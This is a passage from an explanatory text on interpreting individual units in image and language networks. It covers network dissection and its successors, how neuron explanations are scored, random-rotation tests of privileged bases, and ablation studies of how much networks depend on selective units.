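To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people, and the raters didn't know the source of each phrase.

For the fifth layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. Both rates were lower in earlier layers, at 37% and 82% in the first. In the fifth layer, raters accepted automatic labels for scenes most often (86%) and those for textures least often (39%).

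These percentages cover only units that people had already managed to describe, which were 194 of the 256 in the fifth layer. If raters accepted 71% of those, about 138 units, or just over half the layer, had a satisfactory automatic label. The test also has a serious weakness, because raters saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly.

### Concepts that are not on the list

A unit can only get a label that exists in Broden. Zhou and colleagues note that the method would miss a unit that detects the corner of a room, because Broden has no label for it. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools might also go unlabelled, because it would cover too little of any chair to score well on "chair". When Broden lacks the right label, the method may assign a similar but misleading one. In one case, people described a unit as detecting horizontal lines, but network dissection labelled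 it "crosswalk".

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the list of concepts but allowed combinations of them. Their method starts with the single concepts that best match a unit, joins each to another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

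Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise the score without explaining anything, so this increase is less impressive than it looks. For example, if a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, and ten unrelated concepts each cover 5,000 pixels, share 385 of them with the unit and don't overlap one another, then each concept alone scores 0.04. Joining two with OR raises the score to 770 ÷ 14,230, or 0.054, and joining all ten raises it to 3,850 ÷ 51,150, or 0.075, even though every concept is a bad label for the unit.

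Someone still has to read the formulas and judge whether they make sense. Mu and Andreas did this for 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination. Some of these combinations describe a concept that Broden has no word for. For example, the unit for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to detect vertical rails. The other 31% were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

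The search can also miss the best formula, because it discards all but the top ten at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU. Where the labelled concepts overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the older search weren't the best.

Other researchers dropped the fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short phrase for each unit. Its training data came from people who described what the top images of about 20,000 units had in common, with three people for each unit. From these, one model learned how likely a person is to use a description d for a given set of images, and another learned how likely people are to use d for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

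log p(d given the images) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The subtraction penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. MILAN could produce "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent in the older lists. On networks it hadn't seen in training, its phrases were closer to human descriptions than network dissection's labels were (0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25 on a measure of text similarity). MILAN also made mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes and leaving out the cupcakes when it described a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

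Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, labeled units without human descriptions of them by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions that can score how well any text fits any image. Their method scores every test image against each of 20,000 common English words, records the unit's average activation on each image, and chooses the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations.

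The last layer of an image classifier allows a test with known answers, because each unit there stands for one category and the correct label is that category's name. On 267 such units in a network trained to classify places, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name for 58% and network dissection for 44%, using the same images and list of concepts. Hidden units have no known correct label, so people judged the descriptions instead. They found CLIP-Dissect's a good match for about 65% of 500 units.

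The new method averages each unit's map into one number per image, so it can't distinguish a unit that fires on airplanes from one that fires on the sky around them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the locations by having a model mark the regions for any concept a user types in, then builds logical formulas from those regions.

### The other 99.5% of activations

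Network dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas both ignore activations below a unit's top 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues defended this strict threshold by trying looser ones. With a loose threshold, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both got the label "brown", while the strict threshold gave them more specific labels. But the comparison also shows that the label depends on the threshold, and that the horse unit responds to brown things too.

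Network dissection's focus on a unit's strongest activations is a limitation because networks seem to use the weaker ones too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes an experiment in which masking the highest range of activations changed the predictions about as much as masking lower ranges.

La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula of three concepts to match each range. The lowest range mostly got labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same labels recurred across units. In an untrained network, all five ranges got labels of this kind, so the search apparently returns them when there is no concept to find. In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges had such labels, as did 37% of the next ranges and almost none of the higher ones.

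The middle ranges therefore also carry information, often about a different concept from the one at the top. One unit responded to streets throughout, in more and more specific settings as the activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Over the full range of activations, about 85% of the units responded to unrelated concepts, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found for the highest activations. Deciding which concepts are unrelated is subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues note, and a unit with five labels has more chances to look inconsistent than a unit with one. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that a label from the top 0.5% of activations is a poor guide to what a unit does at lower ones.

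*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit's whole range of activations at once, as a weighted sum of concepts. A linear probe does the reverse, predicting a concept from the units. To score a description, the method uses it to predict the unit's activation on images and compares the predictions with the real activations.

### Which scores can be trusted?

By 2025 there were many ways to label a unit and nearly as many ways to score the labels. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two simple tests on 18 of these metrics. Both tests start with a label that fits a unit and a list of the inputs that show the concept. The *missing labels* test deletes half of the list at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The *extra labels* test doubles the list by adding random inputs, as if the explanation were too broad. Either change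 makes the explanation worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score.

They illustrate the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that fires only for pets. They define *recall* as the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. Both "pet" and "animal" have a recall of 1, because all three images that activate the unit show pets, which are also animals. The IoU is 1 for "pet" but only 0.5 for "animal", because the score for "animal" also counts the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the unit.

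A metric passed if its score dropped in more than 90% of cases in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ones. The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU) and AUPRC, a measure designed for rare categories. Recall failed the extra labels test because its score never dropped.

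Most failures involved rare concepts. If a concept appears in five of 10,000 images and a unit detects it perfectly, wrongly labeling five more images lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, which counts agreement over all images, falls only from 100% to 99.95%, because the unit is inactive and the label absent in nearly every image.

The IoU score that the 2017 paper uses for its labels and counts passes these tests. Its check with human raters effectively measures recall, because the raters saw only the images that activated a unit most. They could not tell when a label was too broad, so the 71% is weak evidence that the labels are right, and so is the 91% for the human-written ones. Some newer methods have the opposite problem. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) chooses its formulas by AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit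 more than a random image without it. In the form that Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to this study, AUC fails the missing labels test, so it can favour labels that are too narrow.

Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. IoU can rank a good label above a worse one without establishing whether a score of 0.04 is high enough to accept a label. On units whose correct labels are known, IoU was also worse than correlation at scoring correct labels above wrong ones (0.81 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because IoU reduces each activation to "high" or "not high". They also recommend scoring a label on different images from those used to choose it, which the 2017 procedure doesn't do.

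In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) use mathematics to study whether a label would still hold on different images. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse and derive bounds on how far off a score measured on one set of images can be. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests labels experimentally by building new inputs that contain the proposed concept and checking whether the unit responds.

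### What the labelled units do

All these scores compare a unit's activations with the network's input. Freiesleben, like Barez and colleagues, also wants a causal test, in which removing the unit should take away the network's ability to use the concept. Network dissection doesn't test this, and removing labelled units became a separate line of experiments. Oikarinen and colleagues agree that a unit's effect on the output matters as much as its response to the input, but their framework covers only the input.

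Zhou and colleagues linked unit labels to predictions indirectly, by training a new linear classifier on the last convolutional layer to recognise human activities. The classifier's score is the sum of each unit's activation times its weight, so each unit's contribution is known exactly. For a photograph classified as "fishing", the units that contributed most were labelled person, tree, river and water. The classifier mistook a picture of gardening for cutting vegetables, and one of the units that contributed most was a table detector that had fired on the ground. This method explains the new classifier rather than the original network, but it shows that unit labels can help track down an error.

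Mu and Andreas asked whether a network is more accurate when its well-explained units are active. In the scene network it was, with a modest correlation of 0.31. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units easiest to explain in that model were detecting shortcuts. One fired when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the model towards answering that the sentences contradict each other.

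## Are single units more meaningful than random directions?

Labelling a layer unit by unit makes sense only if single units are more likely to match concepts than other directions in the same layer. In 2013, four years before network dissection, Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption and concluded that it was wrong. The colleagues included Ilya Sutskever, who later co-wrote the sentiment neuron paper.

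### The 2013 experiment

Researchers were already interpreting units from the images that activate them most. If φ(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces, these are the images with the highest value of

φ(x) · e

where e is the direction along the chosen unit. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e with a random direction v, which mixes all the units, and collected the top images again. They used images that the network had not seen in training.

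On handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were nearly all 5s. The same comparison on photographs, using AlexNet, also gave coherent sets for both units and random directions. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the meaning in a network's higher layers.

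They cited word vectors as a similar case. Directions in the space of word vectors capture relations between words, but rotating all the vectors together changes nothing important, so the individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

The evidence is a few rows of pictures that the researchers judged themselves. They didn't count how many units and how many random directions looked coherent, so they could have missed a fairly large difference between the two.

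### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses in 2017. The first is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so units look meaningful only because almost any direction would. The second is that meaningful directions are unusual and training tends to place them on the units. Rotating the layer should distinguish the two. Under the first hypothesis, the rotated units would match about as many concepts as the original units, though different ones. Under the second, they would match fewer.

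They took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and multiplied the activations by a random rotation matrix Q. Each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all 256 original ones. Multiplying by the transpose of Q undoes the rotation, so if f is the network up to this layer and g is the rest,

g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

and the network's output is the same as before for every image. They then ran network dissection on the rotated units, scoring each by its overlap with labelled image regions as usual.

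The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes partway, using fractional powers of Q. The further they turned the axes, the fewer detectors they found.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on places and on another trained on objects. Both networks lost detectors. The places network lost more, but it also started with more.

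The scoring puts the rotated units at a small disadvantage. Network dissection looks only at a unit's highest activations. That is reasonable after a rectifier, where activations are never negative, but a random direction can also take strongly negative values, and those could correspond to a concept. Counting both ends would raise the number of detectors from 20% of the original number to about 40% at most, so this can't explain most of the drop.

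Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from the rotated layer. They froze everything up to that layer and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it, compared with 50.3% for the original network. The later layers evidently don't need each concept to have its own unit.

### How both results can be right

The 2013 experiment used a handful of top images, while the 2017 test measured overlap with labels across the full dataset. Zhou and colleagues give an example where the two methods disagree. In the rotated layer, the top images for the best head detector looked highly consistent, but the detector's IoU over the full dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

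The top images for a random direction could show heads even though the direction misses most heads. In a random direction over 256 units, a typical weight is about 1/16, but a few will be larger. Suppose the head unit gets a weight of 0.2, and the other 255 units together add noise of around 5. An exceptional picture of a head, with an activation of 100, contributes 20, which is well above the noise. An ordinary one, with an activation of 20, contributes only 4, which is too little to stand out from the noise.

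Szegedy and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem, noting that this kind of analysis covers only a subset of the inputs and does not explain what the network does with the rest.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that strongly activate parts of a network, reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units did. This fits both results. The article gives no rates, and its examples of random directions were hand-picked. Still, its observation is probably the best short summary of the dispute, and it is consistent with one-fifth of the detectors remaining after rotation.

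### Why the axes can be special

A *basis* is a set of axes, and it is *privileged* if something about the network gives those axes a special role. In a network that computes only weighted sums, no basis is privileged, because the next layer can undo any rotation.

A function that acts on each unit separately can make a rotation impossible to undo. In the earlier example of trees and doors, a rectifier after the rotation turns a door's (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71). An input with a faint tree and a faint door, which is (0.5, 0.5) before the rotation, also becomes (0, 0.71), so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

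The 2017 test avoided this problem because nothing came between the rotation and its reversal.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes to a layer's units before the activation function can be matched by a change after it. For a rectifier, the only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Tripling a unit before the rectifier, for example, has the same effect as tripling it afterwards. For the sigmoid, an older S-shaped function, only reordering works. With no activation function, every invertible linear transformation works.

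They also proved that the changes a rectifier permits are exactly those that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself, so in that sense the rectifier alone picks out the axes.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much this matters in practice on a small convolutional network that classified photographs with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer just before the rectifier, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining did not restore the network's accuracy, which fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Zhou and colleagues had rotated after the rectifier, and their retraining worked about as well as it did without the rotation.

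The axes clearly matter to the computation, but that doesn't mean concepts will line up with them, and explanations of why they would are more tentative. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) offers one based on counting. With three units, there are eight combinations of positive and negative totals. The rectifier leaves all three units active in one combination, two active in three combinations, only one active in another three, and none active in the last. When only one unit is active, it has to carry whatever the layer still represents about those inputs.

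This suggests that units that are often active alone should be easier to interpret than units usually active alongside others. Klindt and colleagues found this correlation when they measured interpretability by how similar a unit's top images are to each other. That measure has the same weakness as the 2013 experiment, because it ignores images that activate the unit less strongly.

### Changing the activation function

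If units are special because of the function that acts on each one, removing or moving that function should change the result of the rotation test. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on three object-recognition networks: a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 without the rectifier on its block outputs, and a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no such function on its block outputs.

| Network | Function on the block's output | Interpretable units after rotation |
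|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | rectifier | fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | none | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

The theory predicts these results, except for the increase in ConvNeXt, which it doesn't explain. The two networks without the function also started with far fewer units that matched a concept. That fits the theory too, but it makes the lack of a drop weaker evidence, since there were fewer matching units to lose.

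A more direct test is to apply the function along different axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) did this with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Bird applied tanh, which squashes values into the range from −1 to 1, along chosen directions that mostly did not coincide with the units. In the main example, the compressed layer had 24 units and the tanh acted along 48 directions.

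Bird measured where the activations ended up by sweeping a cone from one direction to another and counting the share of activations within about 26 degrees of its centre. After training, but not before, this share peaked at the directions where the tanh acted. In a smaller trained network, sweeps along the units or along random directions found almost nothing.

Bird measured a layer with no activation function immediately before it, so squashing can't have directly produced the clusters. The weights must have learned to place activations in them. Bird concludes that units are not inherently special and matter only because designers usually apply the activation function to each one separately.

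Clusters along a direction don't necessarily correspond to a concept, though. Bird hand-picked a few directions in a network trained on photographs. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, and Bird interpreted it as responding to sky or water at one end and woodland at the other. Bird calls these interpretations subjective and the evidence preliminary. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), points out that the experiment moved the special directions but didn't test a function without any, so it could not establish whether the clustering itself comes from having special directions.

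### Batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues also found fewer interpretable units when they trained AlexNet with batch normalisation in every convolutional layer. Batch normalisation evens out the average and spread of each unit's activations. The number of unique detectors fell considerably, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Different random starting weights barely changed the count, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

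The paper's explanation, offered as an intuition, is that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations. If every direction has a similar spread, no direction stands out, and the network can easily rotate its axes during training. This would have a similar effect to the random rotation.

This is plausible but incomplete. Full whitening would also remove the correlations between units, whereas batch normalisation adjusts each unit separately. It also leaves the rectifier in place, so the axes are still privileged. ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout and still had the most unique detectors of the networks in the 2017 comparison, so batch normalisation doesn't stop a network from having many interpretable units.

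Without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, the network developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%.

### Do separately trained networks choose the same axes?

If training pushed each concept onto its own unit, two networks trained on the same task should have matching units after reordering. Brown and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks from different starting weights and finding the reordering that best matched their units. The match was far from perfect and hardly improved when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At most widths, trained networks matched each other less well than untrained ones did. They conclude that a network can't use just any axes, but doesn't have to use one particular set.

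Other comparisons find more agreement. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended this kind of matching to networks of different sizes by letting a unit be matched partly to each of several units. They found that individual units responded more similarly across networks than chance would predict, even in deep layers. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report consistent axes across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between networks and brains.

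These results are compatible, because a match can be better than chance and still be poor. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling of the units in between. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. When they allowed an arbitrary linear transformation instead, the drop was close to zero. So units correspond to a considerable degree, but part of what two networks share can't be matched one unit at a time.

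Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether the shared axes are useful. They trained 180 networks to classify photographs while pushing each one towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Those pushed towards the reference were more accurate at every layer tested, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. However, the alignment measure depends on what the whole layer represents as well as on its individual units, so pushing a network away from the reference may have removed useful information in addition to changing the axes.

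### Special axes without an activation function

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. This stream should have no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that each layer reads and writes through learned weighted sums, so rotating the whole stream would not change the model's output if the weights were adjusted to compensate.

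But some dimensions of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, these large values should be spread thinly over many dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. So the model doesn't need the special axes, which seem to be a by-product of training. The researchers ruled out several causes and were left suspecting Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why this scaling matters. Rotating a network's parameters before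 training and rotating them back afterward doesn't change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but it does change the one that Adam produces.

These extreme values show that a network can favour certain axes for reasons unrelated to concepts. Most of the stream's content may have no preferred axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the streams of separately trained transformers differ by an almost uniformly random rotation, and that fitting one rotation per pair of models is enough to map concept directions from one to the other. The largest of these models had only about 70 million parameters. But de Varda and colleagues found that units in language models had an advantage over randomly rotated axes, so the question isn't settled.

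### Random directions are easy to beat

The rotation test compares units with random directions. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 86 degrees away from any given direction. Even if a layer had a thousand meaningful directions, 256 random ones would come close to almost none of them. The 80% drop is therefore good evidence that most directions aren't meaningful, but it doesn't show that units are the best directions.

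Suppose a network spreads a concept equally over four units. The concept's direction has a weight of 0.5 on each unit and is 60 degrees away from each. Network dissection might find no good match among the original units or the rotated ones. Finding the concept would then require looking for that particular direction.

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* reported having "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones existed. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues that units are a poor choice, because describing them one by one ignores how networks distribute information and takes an impractical amount of human attention. Klindt and colleagues later clustered the activations in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the directions of those clusters scored higher than the units on their measure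 of interpretability.

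## Does a network depend on its concept-selective units?

A unit can match a concept well and still contribute little to the network's answers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this by removing units from image classifiers one at a time. Removing the units with a clear meaning did not do the most damage, which suggests that the classifiers did not rely mainly on them.

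### Selectivity and damage

Morcos and colleagues scored each unit by its *class selectivity*, meaning how much more it responds to its preferred class than to the others. They averaged the unit's activation over the test images of each class and then calculated

selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

where m is the highest class average and r is the average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

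They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much worse the network did on test images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than the rest.

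Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why some networks generalise to new images and others don't. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, which forces a network to memorise those images because there is no pattern to learn. They then removed units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell much sooner in the networks that had memorised. Adding noise to every unit, which disturbs random directions, had a similar effect. They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. They argue that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to remove something the network needs.

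Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that trying to understand a network by studying them "may be misleading".

They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features, which limits what we can conclude from the result about concept units. Suppose a scene classifier has 365 classes, and a perfect sky detector averages 10 on the 183 classes with sky and 0 on the others. Its selectivity is (10 − 5) ÷ (10 + 5), or 0.33, although it detects sky without error.

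### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) agreed that no single unit matters much to overall accuracy, but they also measured the loss of accuracy in each class. In one of their networks, an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

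The test set has the same number of images for every place, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which lowers the average by 38 ÷ 365, or about 0.1 points, half of the overall drop. Even if removing a unit took accuracy on one class from 100% to zero, the average would fall by only 100 ÷ 365 = 0.27 points.

The same arithmetic partly explains the low correlations that Morcos and colleagues found. A unit with a selectivity of 1 already outputs zero on every image outside its class, so setting it to zero changes nothing there. Removing it can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the test images, which is a tenth on CIFAR-10 and a thousandth on ImageNet. Removing an unselective unit can affect images of every class. Selectivity could therefore be a poor predictor of overall damage even if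 every selective unit were essential to its own class.

The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value it is set to. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, perhaps because a unit that is usually inactive rarely takes its average value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, treats the two methods as different doses of one intervention.

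When a unit is removed, at least one of the 365 classes will probably do noticeably worse by chance, because each class has only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by rotating the layer at random and removing the rotated directions instead of the units. Accuracy on the worst-hit classes then fell less, so the damage from removing real units isn't just noise. In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points for more than half of the units.

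Removing groups of units had larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size made a negligible difference. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off class-specific units in an audio model also affected their classes more than switching off random units did.

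The more selective a unit was, the more accuracy the most affected class tended to lose when the unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which of 365 classes would lose the most accuracy when a given unit was removed. On units from networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time when it used the unit's selectivity for each class, and 39% of the time when it used the unit's match with each labelled concept from network dissection. A random guess would be right 0.3% of the time. The labels therefore help predict which class a unit's removal will affect most, although the classifier was still wrong for most units.

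### Which units does a ski resort need?

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues looked for the units that matter most to each class in VGG-16, another network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer in turn and, for each class, ranked the units by how much their removal hurt the network's recognition of that class on training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out images.

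To score a single class such as "ski resort", they used a balanced test in which ski resorts count for half and all other places together make up the rest. A network that never answers "ski resort" gets 50%, because it is right about all the other places and wrong about every ski resort.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
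|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts leaves the network barely able to recognise them, yet its overall accuracy hardly changes. With only those 20 units left, it recognises ski resorts nearly as well as before but fails at almost everything else. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

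The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is the most persuasive part of the result, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on ski resorts, not by their labels. One class could be a lucky example, so they also compared importance with interpretability across the whole layer. Units that were among the top four for many classes matched labelled concepts better than units that were important to one class or none. The network seems to recognise a place partly by its contents, and it reuses the same detectors for many places. A measure of class selectivity would miss much of this, because a tree detector is useful for forests, parks and ski resorts.

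Adversarial attacks also provide some evidence, without removing any units. An attack changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to see, but enough to make the classifier give the wrong answer. When Bau and colleagues made the network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the false one.

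These experiments show that the trained network uses the 20 units, but the other 492 may also contain information about ski resorts. The later layers were not retrained, so they could only use the signals they had already learned to use. A new classifier trained on the remaining units might still detect ski resorts, much as a classifier could detect sentiment without the sentiment neuron.

### Backups

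If removing a unit greatly reduces a network's performance, the network was using that unit. If performance drops only a little, other units may carry the same information. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives the simplest example, two units with identical outputs. Either can replace the other once the outgoing weights are adjusted, so neither is necessary, even if both are highly informative.

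Training can produce such copies. Dropout switches units off at random, which should stop a network from relying on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues suspected that a network could still perform well under dropout by copying information to just enough units. They trained networks on digits with dropout rates of 10% to 30%. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of removed units passed the dropout rate, and then lost it quickly. One would expect this if the networks had made only as many copies as training required.

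Removing several units at once can reveal redundancy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units and pairs from a small network that recognises digits. Removing a pair did more damage than the two single removals added together. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units in one layer to destroy the network's ability to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Removing them one at a time would probably have made each seem unimportant.

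The effect of removing a unit also depends on how many units there are. The first layer of the digit network had only 20, and removing one of them lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another unit affected almost only the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. As in the larger networks, the specialised unit was easier to interpret but less important to overall accuracy.

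*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) takes other units into account when scoring a unit. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the performance gain from adding the unit over all possible sets of other units. If either of two identical units is enough for a task, removing one from the full network doesn't hurt performance, so ordinary ablation scores both at zero. The Shapley value gives each unit half the gain, because when the two are added in random order, only the first improves performance, and each is equally likely to be first.

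Testing every set of units is impossible in a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the scores by sampling. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 units by their count. Removing the ten with the highest scores lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random units had no effect. So some networks depend heavily on a few units, even for overall accuracy. However, Ghorbani and Zou picked these units for their contribution, so the result doesn't show that units with a clear meaning are the important ones.

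Redundancy may also help explain the negative correlation on CIFAR-10. Amjad and colleagues found that units in deeper layers tend to be both more selective and more redundant. Suppose an early layer has two units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. A later layer has two units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but across all four units, higher selectivity goes with a smaller drop in accuracy, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. When Amjad and colleagues ranked units within each layer and removed them cumulatively, the more selective ones generally mattered more.

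That can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive relationship. The two studies differed in other ways. Amjad and colleagues removed groups of units from fully connected networks, and the link with selectivity was weak in their networks with batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks.

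Backups remain a problem in current work on language models. When researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing the main components first and then testing which of the remaining ones have become important. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons involved in predicting "an" before a vowel. The researchers switched off most other neurons in the same layers and tried all 64 combinations of the six. With all six off, the model's predictions were 4.56 away from the normal ones on a standard measure of distance. Keeping only the strongest neuron on reduced the distance to 0.68, and keeping all six on reduced it to 0.06. Others in the group could partly compensate for the loss of the strongest, which the paper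 calls "redundant voting".

### Training without selective units

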